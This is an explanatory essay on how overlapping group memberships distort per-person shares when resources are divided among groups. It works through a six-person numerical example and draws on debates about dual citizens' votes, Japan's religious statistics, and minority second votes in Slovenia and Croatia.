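# Double counting when individuals belong to several recognized groups at once

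## How one person comes to hold several shares

Double counting arises when someone divides resources among groups that share members. If an allocator gives one share to a nation and another to a religion, a citizen who practises the religion can draw on both, while a fellow citizen outside it can draw on only one. The allocator might be a health department with vaccine doses, a treaty conference with territory to partition, or a powerful AI system carrying out a plan for the resources of space. A *recognized group* is one that the allocation rule treats as entitled to a share, and it might be based on nationality, religion, culture or moral views. Most people belong to several groups of these kinds, so overlap is normal.

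Under some rules, though, the effects of overlap cancel out exactly, so it doesn't change what people receive. And some of the inequality that looks like double counting arises because certain groups are small, so each member gets a large part of the group's share. An example with six people and 120 units of a resource is enough to tell these cases apart.

### Dividing by head and dividing by group

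Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, according to *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The essay adds that their allocation among countries, companies or individuals could shape the future for a very long time. The simplest division gives one equal share to each person alive at the time. It requires no list of recognized groups, and parties who would argue for years over a subtler formula might still agree to it.

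*AI 2040*, a recent scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes the US and Chinese governments acting to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. It is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to the critical essay *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the scenario's epilogue distributes claims on space resources broadly and then lets the owners sell them. The critic expects the rich to buy up the claims, as happened when post-Soviet Russia gave its citizens shares in state companies and most sold them cheaply, and would rather forbid sales.

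Even this scheme includes a group, since the epilogue mentions a plan to set aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. If ten out of 100 people are altruists, and the other 90% is divided equally among all 100, each altruist gets 1.9% of everything and each of the others gets 0.9%. The planners intend the altruists to have a second share, but in most of the cases below nobody decided on the second share, and it results only from how the shares are calculated.

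Allocating shares per person can also go wrong if people can copy themselves. The critic favours leaving most resources for later rounds of allocation, and a commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objected that people would break such a process by cloning themselves. The critic replied that an allocator could treat all the clones of one entity as that one entity, which is the simplest form of rule against double counting.

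One reason to assign shares to groups is that groups do the bargaining. *Carving up the future* notes that Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and that within 15 months Spain and Portugal had negotiated a treaty partitioning the Americas, with no maps and only the accounts of a single voyage to guide them. The essay suggests that the groups in power as superintelligence approaches may settle the long-term future with similar haste, perhaps at a convention of governments and AI companies. The negotiators would naturally assign shares to states and companies.

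There are also better reasons to give shares to groups. People want resources partly for things they can only have together, such as a territory under their own laws, or a place where enough people speak their language to keep it alive. A share that a group holds in common is also harder for any one member to sell, which would partly address the worry about Russian vouchers. And someone unsure which moral view is right might want the people who hold each serious view to control some part of the future, even if there are few of them.

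Group targets can also correct a shortfall in what one group receives. *Equity Promotion in Online Resource Allocation* (Xu and Xu, 2021) cites a press report from early in the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, when about 48% of recipients in New Jersey were White and only 3% were Black, though about 15% of the state's population is Black. Xu and Xu set a target for each group, defined by attributes such as race, gender or age, and look for a policy that maximizes the lowest ratio of people served to target among the groups.

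Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls it a very open question what mix of democracy, markets and AI advice should determine the use of space resources. It also proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an AI to enforce property rights and other rules. That AI would protect whatever division came first, including any double shares, until a legitimate authority changed the rules. *On owning galaxies* rejects the premise of all these schemes, arguing that a vastly superhuman AI that nominally respected property could still get people to sign theirs away. That may well be right about galaxies, but the arithmetic of overlapping groups would still apply to vaccines, grants and anything else that people divide by group today.

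### From group shares to personal totals

A *group share* is the part of the total that a rule assigns to one group. A *personal total* is what one person receives through all their groups added together. To find it, take each group the person belongs to, multiply the group share by the part of it that reaches that person, and add up the results:

$$T_i = \sum_{g \,\ni\, i} S_g \, w_{ig}$$

Here $T_i$ is the personal total of person $i$, $S_g$ is the share of group $g$, and $w_{ig}$ is the fraction of that share which reaches person $i$. If the group splits its share evenly among $n_g$ members, then $w_{ig} = 1/n_g$. The sum runs over every group that person $i$ belongs to, so someone in two or three groups receives part of each group's share.

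Splitting each group's share evenly among its members is a simplification. A government might keep most of its nation's share for a ruling circle, so that an ordinary citizen's $w_{ig}$ is close to zero. A religion might build a temple, which all its members can use at once. Adherents of a moral view might use their group's share to leave a planet wild, which gives them influence over the future but no extra consumption. The formula fits best when groups pass on something divisible, as the example assumes.

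The six people are Ana, Ben, Cai, Dee, Eli and Fay, and there are 120 units to divide. An equal share per person would be 20. The allocator recognizes four groups instead:

- nation N1: Ana, Ben, Cai and Dee
- nation N2: Eli and Fay
- religion R: Ana and Eli
- moral view V: Ana and Ben

The first rule makes group shares proportional to size and uses *full counting*, meaning that each person counts as one whole member of every group they belong to. The alternative is to split each person into membership fractions that add up to one. N1 has four of the six people, so its proportional claim is two thirds of the resource, or 80 units. N2, R and V have two people each and claim 40 units apiece. The claims total 200 units, but only 120 are available.

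Xu and Xu note that their vaccine targets can also add up to more than one when groups overlap. This needn't give anyone extra doses, because a 70-year-old Black woman might count toward three targets, for age, race and gender, and still get one dose. But in the example each group hands out its own parcel, and Ana collects from three groups. The parcels can also total at most 120 units, so the allocator must cut every claim to 60%. N1 ends up with 48 units and the other three groups with 24 each.

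The same result is easier to reach by counting memberships. There are ten: four in N1 and two in each of the other groups. Dividing the 120 units by ten gives 12 per membership. Ana has three memberships and gets 36, Ben and Eli have two each and get 24 each, and Cai, Dee and Fay have one each and get 12 each. An equal division would give each person 20, so Ana, Ben and Eli together gain 24 units, all of which come from the other three people, who lose 8 each.

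Now suppose the allocator gives every group the same share whatever its size, as negotiators might if each group insisted on parity. Each group gets 30 units. A member of N1 receives a quarter of that, 7.5, and a member of N2, R or V receives half, 15. Ana gets 7.5 from her nation, 15 from her religion and 15 from her moral view, for a total of 37.5. Eli gets 30, Ben 22.5, Fay 15, and Cai and Dee 7.5 each.

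### More groups or smaller groups

Ana gets the most under both rules. Double counting explains all of the inequality when shares follow group size, but only part of it when groups get equal shares. Cai and Fay each belong to only one group, yet with equal group shares Fay gets twice as much as Cai, because Fay's group, N2, has half as many members as Cai's group, N1.

So there is a *membership-number effect*, which comes from belonging to more groups than other people do, and a *group-size effect*, which comes from belonging to smaller ones. The two can be separated in this example. Both rules spread 120 units over ten memberships, so the average membership is worth 12 units under either. When shares follow group size, every membership is worth exactly 12 units, so a person's total differs from 20 only because of how many memberships they have. Switching to equal group shares changes what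 memberships are worth but not how many each person has, so any difference it makes is due to group size.

| Person | Groups | Total, shares by size | Total, equal group shares | Membership-number effect | Group-size effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | N1, R, V | 36 | 37.5 | +16 | +1.5 |
| Ben | N1, V | 24 | 22.5 | +4 | −1.5 |
| Cai | N1 | 12 | 7.5 | −8 | −4.5 |
| Dee | N1 | 12 | 7.5 | −8 | −4.5 |
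| Eli | N2, R | 24 | 30 | +4 | +6 |
| Fay | N2 | 12 | 15 | −8 | +3 |

Nearly all of Ana's advantage comes from having three memberships. The small size of two of her groups helps her and the large size of her nation hurts her, for a net gain of 1.5 units from group size. Eli gains the most from group size because both his groups have only two members. Ben and Eli have the same number of memberships but end up 7.5 units apart.

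The effect of group size can outweigh the effect of holding several memberships. If Eli moves from N2 to N1 and the group shares stay equal, Fay becomes the only member of N2 and receives all 30 of its units. Ben and Eli, who have two memberships each, receive 21 units each. Double counting does not explain Fay's larger share, because Fay has only one membership.

If the allocator recognized only the two nations and gave each 60 units, nobody would belong to two groups, but each member of N2 would still get 30 units and each member of N1 only 15. Correcting for overlap would not change this gap. To reduce it, the allocator would have to change how a group's share depends on its size.

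### When overlap cancels out

Go back to shares that follow size, with full counting and even splits. A person's total then depends on only one thing about them, the number of memberships they hold compared with the average:

$$T_i = \frac{Q}{P} \times \frac{k_i}{\bar{k}}$$

$Q$ is the quantity to divide, $P$ the number of people, $k_i$ the number of memberships person $i$ has, and $\bar{k}$ the average number of memberships per person. In the example, $Q/P$ is 20 and $\bar{k}$ is 10/6. Ana has three memberships, 1.8 times the average, so she receives 1.8 × 20 = 36.

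If everyone has the same number of memberships, whether one or fifty, $k_i$ equals $\bar{k}$ and each person gets the equal share, $Q/P$. Nobody gains from being counted more than once, because everyone is counted equally often.

Cai presumably has some outlook on religion and morality too, but the allocator doesn't recognize it. Suppose the allocator also recognized a second religion, to which Ben, Cai, Dee and Fay belong, and a second moral view, which Cai, Dee, Eli and Fay hold. All six people would then have a nation, a religion and a moral view. There would be 18 memberships worth 6⅔ units each, so everyone would receive 20 units. Ana would belong to the same three groups as before, but her total would fall from 36 units to 20. Her original total depended as much on what the allocator failed to recognize about other people as on anything about her.

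Giving everyone the same number of memberships removes only the effect of that number. All six people have three memberships, but if each of the six groups got 20 units, Ana and Eli would have 25 units each, Ben and Fay 20, and Cai and Dee 15.

When shares follow group size, double counting distorts the result only where people differ in how many recognized groups they belong to. They can differ in two ways, which depend on the *kind of group*, meaning a category such as nations or religions. In the running example, all the overlap is *across* kinds. Ana belongs to a nation, a religion and a moral view, and nobody belongs to two nations. Almost everyone can be expected to belong to groups of several kinds. This overlap distorts the result when the allocator's list has gaps, because people whose religion or outlook isn't recognized have one fewer membership counted.

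Overlap *within* a kind is less common. Most people have one nation, but a dual national has two. Suppose Fay, in the original example, acquires citizenship of N1 and keeps that of N2. There are now eleven memberships, worth about 10.9 units each. Fay's total rises from 12 to 21.8, and everybody else loses a little, with Cai and Dee falling to 10.9 and Ana to 32.7. Recognizing more religions or moral views would not remove Fay's advantage, because she would still have one more nation than the others even if the list of every kind were complete. This arithmetic shows who loses when Fay or Ana receives more, but not whether either has a good claim to the extra.

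### A country with more adherents than people

Religious membership in Japan overlaps on a large scale within one kind of group. MEXT's *文部科学白書2025* (2026), the annual white paper of Japan's education ministry, reports 175,054,047 religious adherents at the end of 2024. About 86.4 million were Shinto, 80.5 million Buddhist, 1.9 million Christian and 6.4 million of other faiths. The country's population was 123.05 million in October 2025, according to the preliminary census count in the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *News Bulletin June 25, 2026* (2026). That is roughly 1.42 religious memberships per resident, though the counts are nine months apart.

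If an allocator divided resources among Japan's religions in proportion to these figures, and each religion split its share evenly among its members, each membership would be worth about 70% of what a resident would get under an equal split. A Christian who belonged to no other religion would get that 70%, a person on both a Shinto and a Buddhist roll would get about 141%, and a person on no roll would get nothing.

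The extra 52 million reflects differences in counting as well as people with two religions. The US State Department's *2023 Report on International Religious Freedom* cites experts who attribute an earlier total of 179 million both to the many citizens who affiliate with more than one religion and to differences in how religious organizations define and count followers. MEXT attaches a similar note to its own figures. *Why Do Japan's "Believer Counts" Exceed the Population?* (2025) reports that some denominations count the names on their rolls, some count by family, and some include people who were once affiliated. A Buddhist temple may still list households that moved to another prefecture.

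An outdated roll inflates a group's share without giving anyone a second membership. The temple would draw resources for families who have gone, and its remaining members would split them. This is a third way for totals to become unequal, separate from overlap and group size. The official figures can't show how much of Japan's surplus comes from outdated rolls, because they are totals reported by organizations and don't link the entries that belong to one person.

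Surveys give a very different picture from the official count. *Why Do Japan's "Believer Counts" Exceed the Population?* compares that count with a 2018 survey by the broadcaster NHK, in which 32% of respondents said they believed in nothing religious, 38% said they believed in Buddhas and 31% in gods, with more than one answer allowed. Yet Doshisha University's *Understanding Japan's Complex Religious Landscape* (2026) reports that millions of Japanese who call themselves nonreligious take part in Shinto and Buddhist rituals. Small changes in the wording of a survey question can also shift the estimate of how religious the country is. Before dividing anything, an allocator would have to decide whether someone who visits a shrine at New Year, has a family grave at a temple and tells a pollster they have no religion has two memberships, one or none.

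## Whether people in more groups deserve more

When shares follow group size, full counting gives Ana 36 units for her three memberships and Cai 12 units for one. Cai may have a fair complaint, depending on whether Ana's extra memberships bring extra needs. Her religion may give her a need that Cai doesn't have, which could justify some extra. But if it only puts her name on a second list, she gains at Cai's expense for no good reason.

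The closest worked-out version of this dispute is about dual citizens, who can often vote in two countries. Philosophers disagree about whether they have too much power in total or the right amount in each country.

### Equal power over the world

In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) ask why dual citizens may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in the same election. They consider and reject several excuses. Their premise is that democratic equality requires everyone to have equal power over the world through voting.

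One defence of the second vote is the *all-affected principle*, which holds that people should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. Someone who owns property in both Australia and the United States has interests in both countries and so should vote in both. Goodin and Tanasoca accept this, but deny that the owner should have more total voting power than someone with property only in Australia. They propose that each person get a fixed quantum of voting power and divide it among places according to the size of their stake in each (quoted in Angell and Huseby 2020, *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*). The owner would cast fractional votes that sum to one, perhaps half a vote in each country. Angell and Huseby call this the *Equal Quantum Criterion*.

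Giving each person fractions of a vote that sum to one doesn't guarantee equal power, because a vote in a powerful country may do more than a vote in a weak one. Goodin and Tanasoca acknowledge that a person who votes in two places may have no more power over the world than a person who votes once in some third place. Equalizing power would require measuring each state's power, and Angell and Huseby say that Goodin and Tanasoca give no clear account of how to do that.

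The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns faced this question herself after becoming a Dutch citizen and keeping her Belgian citizenship. In *One woman, two votes*, Robeyns (2013) concluded that people may hold two passports but should not have two votes. She suggested that dual citizens rank their citizenships, with the second carrying every right except the vote. One commenter replied that he had a vote in his labor union and another in a professional organization, and asked who was wronged by that. Another proposed dividing each person's vote by percentage across jurisdictions, but not letting people change the percentages at every election, because they would shift their weight to wherever the race was close. During the discussion, Robeyns moved toward the view that people may vote for two governments if both significantly affect their lives.

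Dual citizens could also keep one full vote and lose the other. *The Right to Vote of Non-Resident Citizens* (Paris 2025) proposes that citizens who live abroad lose their vote at home while they live in a country where they are also citizens. A Spanish student in Germany would keep voting in Spain until she became a German citizen, then vote only in Germany, and regain her Spanish vote if she moved back. This is single assignment, with residence determining which membership counts. In *The Ethics of Multiple Citizenship*, Tanasoca would separate the rights of citizenship so that a second citizenship carried only some of them. She would also tax multiple citizenship, because she thinks it is mostly available to the global rich and adds to their advantages.

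### Weight that follows the stakes

Angell and Huseby think that a person's total voting power is the wrong thing to equalize. They hold that the weight of someone's vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects them, compared with how much it affects everyone else:

$$v_{iD} = \frac{a_{iD}}{\sum_j a_{jD}}$$

Here $v_{iD}$ is the weight of person $i$ on decision $D$, and $a_{iD}$ is how much the decision affects that person's interests, allowing for the number and importance of the interests at stake. The formula has no term for votes on other decisions, so the rule is independent as well as proportional. They call it the *Independent Proportionality Criterion*.

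Angell and Huseby illustrate their view with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to a different person, who favors it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, so everyone loses on the matter they care about most. If votes are instead weighted by how much each person is affected, and each proposal affects its supporter eight times as much as either opponent, the supporter has 80% of the weight and all three proposals pass. Angell and Huseby base their view on personal autonomy, the idea that people should be at least co-authors of the collective decisions that shape their lives. They don't think autonomy should always be maximized, since that could justify taking the vote from a few people to benefit many.

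The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that "one person, one vote" is persuasive because people usually apply it to general political questions, where stakes are roughly equal. This would explain why the slogan is so widely accepted even if stakes should determine weight. When stakes are blatantly unequal, they argue, equal votes put the people most affected under the control of people who are barely affected. Angell and Huseby agree, and conclude that the slogan does not support an equal quantum when stakes differ.

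Angell and Huseby argue against the equal quantum mainly with the example of Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. The two have about equal control over their lives. Each then falls in love with someone in Australia and starts to visit, so Australian border rules and citizenship laws now matter equally to both. If everyone must have equal power over the world, Albert's vote in Australia should weigh less than Brita's, because his French vote already gives him influence over a nuclear power. Albert would then have less say over the decisions that affect his life than Brita has over those that affect hers. Angell and Huseby call this *resource fetishism*, because the rule equalizes a resource for its own sake rather than for what it does for people.

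The case is persuasive against equal power, but it doesn't work against the simpler rule that each person's fractional votes sum to one. Under that rule Albert and Brita could each cast half a vote at home and half in Australia. Neither would have a complaint against the other, though both might have one against a neighbor who never leaves home and has a full vote there. French law governs Albert as much as it did before he met his partner, but he now has half as much say in it.

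One difficulty for independent proportionality is that a billionaire with investments in a dozen countries has interests in a great many decisions. Goodin and Tanasoca object that giving more votes to people with more material interests would defeat the purpose of democratic equality. Angell and Huseby reply that other people have interests in the same decisions. When a proposed factory needs approval, its owner has money at stake, but many neighbors may care about wildlife, recreation or affordable housing. They also hold that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, so a small group of poor people who stand to lose a site important to their traditional way of life might outweigh the billionaire. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence in total than some poor people.

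This reply depends heavily on the extra importance of autonomy for people who have little. Without that assumption, an allocator who measured interests honestly might well find that the rich have more of them. Measuring interests would also be hard. Angell and Huseby grant that an official body might struggle to collect data on how much each decision affects each person, and that collecting it might intrude on privacy. An equal quantum requires much less information. Angell and Huseby set this advantage aside because Goodin and Tanasoca offer the equal quantum as an ideal, but an allocator who has to use one of these rules can't ignore it.

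### More weight for people who have too little

Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to reconcile democracy with justice by giving more voting weight to people who are worse off than justice requires. As Angell and Huseby present the view, a person's stake in a decision depends on the gap between how well off they are and how well off they ought to be. Angell and Huseby call this the *Prioritarian Criterion*, after the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who have less.

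The first objection is that extra votes may not help the people who get them. A disadvantaged voter with mistaken ideas about justice might use the extra votes to elect a candidate whose policies leave that voter even worse off. The rule would then give the voter still more weight at the next election, making the candidate's re-election more likely. The second objection is that people disagree about what justice requires, and weighting votes would impose one answer before anyone had voted on it.

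Their last objection is that the rule measures the wrong thing. Suppose a decision could ruin A's life plans and would barely affect B's, but A is exactly as well off as justice requires and B is slightly worse off. As they read the rule, B gets more weight, which seems plainly wrong. But their reading may be uncharitable. In a passage they quote, Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by a decision's *impact* on a person's advantage. If priority for the badly off multiplies this impact rather than replacing it, A would still get more weight than B unless the priority were extreme.

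### From votes to units

Goodin and Tanasoca compared having more interests to having expensive tastes, which other people have no duty to pay for. Angell and Huseby answer that voting power isn't scarce across issues. If Albert has a say in one more decision than Brita, she loses nothing, as long as that decision doesn't affect her. This is why Angell and Huseby can ignore the votes a person has elsewhere.

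Units are scarce, so counting Ana more than once leaves less for others. If the allocator counted her only in N1, each of the eight memberships would be worth 15 units. Counting her in R and V as well lowers that to 12, so Cai, Dee and Fay each receive 3 fewer units. The argument for independence therefore fails when all the group shares come out of one pool, and the comparison with expensive tastes becomes relevant again. The argument would still hold if each group had its own resources. For example, if Ana's co-religionists paid for everything with their own donations, her membership in their group would take nothing from Cai.

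Separate votes can also influence a shared decision. A commenter on Robeyns's post pointed out that the heads of the EU's national governments decide matters together in the European Council, so someone who votes in two member states has influence there twice, despite having only one vote for the European Parliament. The deciding factor in both settings is whether a person's separate entitlements affect something that everyone shares.

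The equal quantum fits divisible resources better than it fits votes. Goodin and Tanasoca had no agreed measure of power, but units of a resource are easy to add up, and the natural counterpart of equal power is a total of 20 units for each person. The charge of resource fetishism also applies here, since units matter only for what people can do with them. If Fay needs costly medical care, 20 units will do less for her than for Dee. But this is a reason to give Fay more because she is ill, however many groups she belongs to.

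The argument for giving priority to the badly off gains the most from the move from votes to resources. The worry that disadvantaged voters might vote against their own interests mostly disappears, because a poor person who receives ten more units is ten units better off whatever their politics. People still disagree about justice, but an allocator has to take some view of it. This argument doesn't favor people with many memberships as such. If Cai is the poorest of the six, full counting gives the poorest person a third of what Ana gets. Full counting would help the badly off only if people in more recognized groups tended to be worse off, and nothing about belonging to several groups makes that likely in general. An allocator can help disadvantaged people more directly, for instance by reserving places for disadvantaged groups.

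### Whether membership creates a need

The idea that weight should follow stakes can still support Ana if her memberships give her needs that Cai lacks, as some memberships plausibly do. A person whose religion requires communal worship needs a place for it, and a person whose first language is rare needs schools and books that markets are unlikely to supply. Few people choose their first language, and it is hard to give up, so it seems unfair to compare the needs it creates to expensive tastes.

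Yet 12 units per membership is a poor measure of need. Full counting gives Ana the same amount whether she is devout or has not attended a service since childhood. Needs can also overlap. If N1 and R use the same language, one school could serve both groups, but Ana would receive a separate payment for each. Cai may have comparable needs that no recognized group represents, such as a hall for secular ceremonies or time with a circle of friends. Before treating Ana's religion as an extra need, the allocator would have to check what needs go unmet among people outside it.

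Moral views are a harder case. Ana and Ben hold view V and want the world to go a certain way, but it isn't obvious that this gives them a need that other people should meet. The better reason for giving V a share was the allocator's own uncertainty about which moral view is right. On that reasoning, the 24 units are meant to promote what V values, so Ana and Ben hold them more like trustees than owners, and the reason for the share no longer applies if they use the units for themselves.

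### Who pays for the temple

Many group shares would go to common goods, such as a temple or a language school, that can't be divided among members. Suppose R spends its 24 units on a temple for Ana and Eli. An allocator who wants to compare personal totals has to decide how much of the 24 to count toward each person's total.

One option is to count none of the temple's units toward Ana's and Eli's totals, since neither of them received any. Ana's recorded total would fall from 36 to 24. But the temple used units that could have gone to Cai, Dee or Fay, and if common goods didn't count, any group could protect its members from a correction by turning its whole share into buildings. The opposite option is to count 24 units toward each of their totals, because one person's use of the temple doesn't reduce the other's. Ana's total would then be 48, and the six totals would add up to 144, although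 there were only 120 units to divide. Those totals may describe how much people benefit, but they can't show how the units were distributed.

Splitting the cost, at 12 units each, charges every unit once. This addresses Cai's complaint, which is about units that went to others. But it disadvantages small groups, because a school or a temple can cost about the same whether two people use it or four. Suppose each nation needs a school in its own language, each school costs 12 units, and each person is entitled to 20 units in total. Members of N1 pay 3 units each for their school and have 17 left. Members of N2 pay 6 and have 14 left. Like Cai, Fay gets a school in her own language, but she has less left for everything else because fewer people speak that language.

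The allocator could instead pay for both schools first and then divide the remaining 96 units equally, which leaves everyone with 16. Each member of N1 gets one unit less than under the previous scheme, and each member of N2 gets two more. This seems fair if everyone should have a school in their own language. It also means the school doesn't count against anyone's total.

Suppose a temple for R costs another 12 units. If the allocator treats it as the private choice of Ana and Eli, they pay 6 units each and keep 10. If the allocator pays for it first, everyone keeps 14, and Cai has given up 2 units for a building Cai may never enter. The second option is easier to defend if people outside R can have something comparable that matters as much to them. So the most defensible rule is probably to charge members for the common goods they use, except those that the allocator provides to everyone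 in some form.

Even this rule can misstate what people got when some members didn't want the good or when outsiders enjoy it. Ana might have voted against the temple. If V uses its share to keep a planet wild, Cai may be as glad of it as Ben is, and counting the planet only toward Ana's and Ben's totals would overstate what they got. But if the totals are meant to measure power, as Goodin and Tanasoca would want, the planet should count toward Ana's and Ben's totals, because they decided what happened to it.

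### Slovenia's second vote

Slovenia gives members of its Italian and Hungarian minorities an additional vote. The constitution reserves one of the National Assembly's 90 seats for each minority. Members of these minorities vote for their own deputy and also vote in the general election. The minority deputies have the same status as the other deputies.

Slovenia's constitutional court upheld the second vote for Italian and Hungarian speakers in 1998. According to the *Report on Dual Voting for Persons Belonging to National Minorities* (2008) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, the court found it compatible with equality because treaties with Italy and Hungary guaranteed it. A treaty can explain why Slovenia owes these voters a second vote that it doesn't owe others, but it doesn't show that they need one more than members of a minority without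 a treaty.

The Venice Commission distinguished two kinds of electoral equality. *Equal voting rights* means that everyone has the same number of votes, and *equal voting power* means that seats are evenly distributed, so that votes count about equally. Reserving seats for a minority, or letting its parties into parliament with fewer votes, can affect voting power but leaves each person with the same number of votes. Dual voting gives some people a second vote, which violates equal voting rights, the more basic of the two. *Minority Rights Questions Addressed by the Venice Commission in 2008* (Garrone and Granata Menghini, 2010), written by two people who worked for the commission, explains that the commission therefore examines dual voting more strictly than other measures.

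It stopped short of rejecting dual voting altogether. An absolute ban would be unusual in human rights law, the Venice Commission reasoned, and other ways of representing a minority might not always be available. After a dictatorship that repressed minorities, a second vote might be the only way to guarantee a minority its own deputy and also let its members take part in national politics like everyone else. The commission concluded that dual voting is an exceptional measure that needs a basis in the constitution, and that it is justified only if:

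- no less restrictive measure that leaves equal voting rights intact would achieve the aim
- it is transitional
- it concerns only a small minority

The commission also wanted periodic reviews, to keep the measure temporary. It limited dual voting to small minorities because larger ones can win seats through other means, such as special constituencies or a more proportional electoral system. For divisible resources, a simpler reason for the same limit is that it keeps other people's losses small. If one person in a hundred has two memberships and everyone else has one, the others each lose about 1% of an equal share. In the running example, half the people have more than one membership, and Cai loses 40%.

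Slovenia meets the condition about size, but its arrangement doesn't look transitional. The constitution permanently entitles each of the two communities to elect a deputy, and Slovenia has kept the second vote. A less restrictive measure might be enough, since Slovenia could keep the two seats and ask minority voters to choose between the minority ballot and the general one. However, the expert committee that monitors the Council of Europe's convention on national minorities welcomed the Slovenian system in 2002.

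Cyprus has a weaker version, in which Maronites, Armenians and Latins vote as members of the Greek community and each group also elects its own representative. These representatives can put their group's views to the House of Representatives, but their role is only consultative. This gives the groups an extra voice while taking little power from other voters. An allocator could likewise consult a group without giving it a separate share.

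### Croatia's attempt

In 2010 Croatia tried to give some minority voters a second vote, but its constitutional court struck the measure down before anyone had used it. At the time, minority voters had to choose at each election between the general ballot and a minority ballot, and parliament reserved eight seats for minority deputies. That June, parliament voted by 129 to 3, with four abstentions, to let members of minorities below 1.5% of the population vote on both ballots and elect five deputies of their own. Serbs, the only minority above 1.5%, would be guaranteed at least three seats through the general election but would get no second vote.

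Đuro Kalanja, one of the law's challengers, used 2001 census figures to argue that Serbs were underrepresented. He divided 201,631 Serbs by three seats and got 67,210 people per deputy, compared with 25,950 for the smaller minorities and 28,408 for Croats. His calculation assigned the 140 general seats to Croats alone, although everyone could vote for those seats. If the whole population of about 4.44 million shares them, and the 129,752 members of the smaller minorities also share five more, the smaller minorities have about 2.2 times as many seats per person as Croats. Most of that advantage comes from counting their members in two electorates.

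In July 2011 the Croatian Constitutional Court (2011) accepted that the constitution allows an additional vote for minorities in principle, but it found two faults with this measure. First, deputies elected only by additional votes would not represent the people as a whole, so a law of constitutional rank had to define their powers beforehand, and no such law existed. Second, the measure failed the test of proportionality, for which the court relied on the Venice Commission's conditions. Minorities already had reserved seats, and the government had not explained why these were no longer enough. The court thought a second vote could hardly integrate minorities better than the seats had, and that it would damage the equality of votes far more.

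The court added that the government had not assessed how a second vote would affect representation in a country where people are free to choose their national affiliation. Presumably the danger is that some voters would declare a minority identity to get the extra vote. Allocating a share for each membership would give people a similar reason to join more groups.

The Croatian Constitutional Court also struck down the guaranteed Serb seats, because the constitution doesn't allow guaranteed seats for any group within the general election. But it rejected the claim that the law discriminated against Serbs by denying them the second vote. It held that different measures can suit minorities of different sizes, and that voters of every nationality could have helped Serb lists win more than their three guaranteed seats. The court restored the earlier rules, under which minorities have reserved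 seats and each minority voter chooses at each election whether to vote for those seats or on the general ballot.

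## Scaling memberships so that each person counts once

An allocator could count Ana in only one of her groups, as Croatia does with its minority voters. Because units divide more easily than ballots, the allocator could also count part of her in each group.

### Three ways to count Ana

Full counting requires only a list of each person's groups. It gives the correct size for each group, such as two adherents for R. But the sizes add up to ten for six people, and they don't show that three of the ten memberships are Ana's.

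*Single assignment* counts each person in only one group, so the sizes add up to six. Besides the list, it needs a rule for choosing each person's group. The allocator can ask people which group they prefer, draw lots or follow a fixed order of priority. If nations come first, N1 has a size of 4 and gets 80 units, N2 gets 40, and R and V get nothing. If the order is religion, moral view, nation, then Ana and Eli count for R, Ben for V, Cai and Dee for N1, and Fay for N2. R and N1 then get 40 units each, and V and N2 get 20 each. Either way the allocator discards four of the ten memberships, and which groups lose them depends on the priority order.

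*Equal fractional counting* keeps all ten memberships but shrinks them. A person in $k$ groups counts as $1/k$ of a member in each. Ana counts as a third of a member in N1, R and V, Ben and Eli as half a member in each of their two groups, and Cai, Dee and Fay as whole members of their nations. The sizes are:

- N1: $\tfrac13 + \tfrac12 + 1 + 1 = \tfrac{17}{6}$
- N2: $\tfrac12 + 1 = \tfrac32$
- R: $\tfrac13 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac56$
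- V: $\tfrac13 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac56$

The scaled group sizes add up to six, so each person brings 20 units. R's size of 5/6 no longer indicates how many adherents it has. Equal fractions also don't reflect how much a group matters to someone, so Ana counts as one third of a member of R whether or not she ever attends a service. Unequal fractions could, if the allocator had a way to set them.

| Group | Full counting | Single assignment, nation first | Single assignment, religion first | Equal fractions |
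|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 48 | 80 | 40 | 56.7 |
| N2 | 24 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| R | 24 | 0 | 40 | 16.7 |
| V | 24 | 0 | 20 | 16.7 |

Moving from full counting to equal fractions raises both nations' shares and lowers those of R and V. Each group's share is multiplied by its members' average fraction divided by the average over all memberships, which is 6/10, or 0.6. R's two members have an average fraction of about 0.42, so R keeps 69% of its 24 units. N2's members average 0.75, so its share grows by a quarter. A group therefore loses share if its members have many other recognized affiliations, regardless of its size.

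Fractions can also avoid a statistical bias caused by single assignment. *On provision of UK neighbourhood population statistics beyond 2021* (Zhang, 2021) considers people who appear at several addresses in official records, such as students with a parental address and a university one. Suppose each of 100 students has a 60% chance of living at the university address. Assigning each student to the more likely address puts all 100 in the university town and none in their home towns. Zhang compares this to an election in which the winner takes every vote, and shows that it biases local population counts. Counting each student as 0.6 in the university town and 0.4 in the home town gives the right counts on average, if the true address is on the list and the probabilities are correct.

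This argument applies only partly to Ana. A student has one usual address, and the fractions represent uncertainty about which it is. Ana certainly belongs to all three of her groups, so there is no true size of R for the fractions to estimate, and the case for using them has to rest on fairness.

### Using the fractions twice

Sizing the groups by fractions doesn't by itself stop Ana from collecting more than other people. N1 gets 56.7 units, and if it splits them per head, each of its four members receives about 14.2. Each member of N2 receives 15, and each member of R or V about 8.3. Ana's total is then 30.8 units and Cai's is 14.2. The gap is smaller than under full counting, which gave them 36 and 12, but Ana still receives more than twice as much as Cai.

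The remaining gap arises because R treats Ana as a whole member when it splits its share, although she added only a third to its size. To remove the gap, each group has to split its share in proportion to the same fractions that determined its size. N1 would give 20 units each to Cai and Dee, 10 to Ben and 6⅔ to Ana. R would give 10 to Eli and 6⅔ to Ana, and V would give 10 to Ben and 6⅔ to Ana. N2 would give 20 to Fay and 10 to Eli, so each person would receive 20 in total.

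Applying the fractions only at the second step doesn't work either. If full counting sets the group shares at 48, 24, 24 and 24, and each group then divides its share among its members in proportion to their fractions, Ana gets 24.8 and Fay gets 16.

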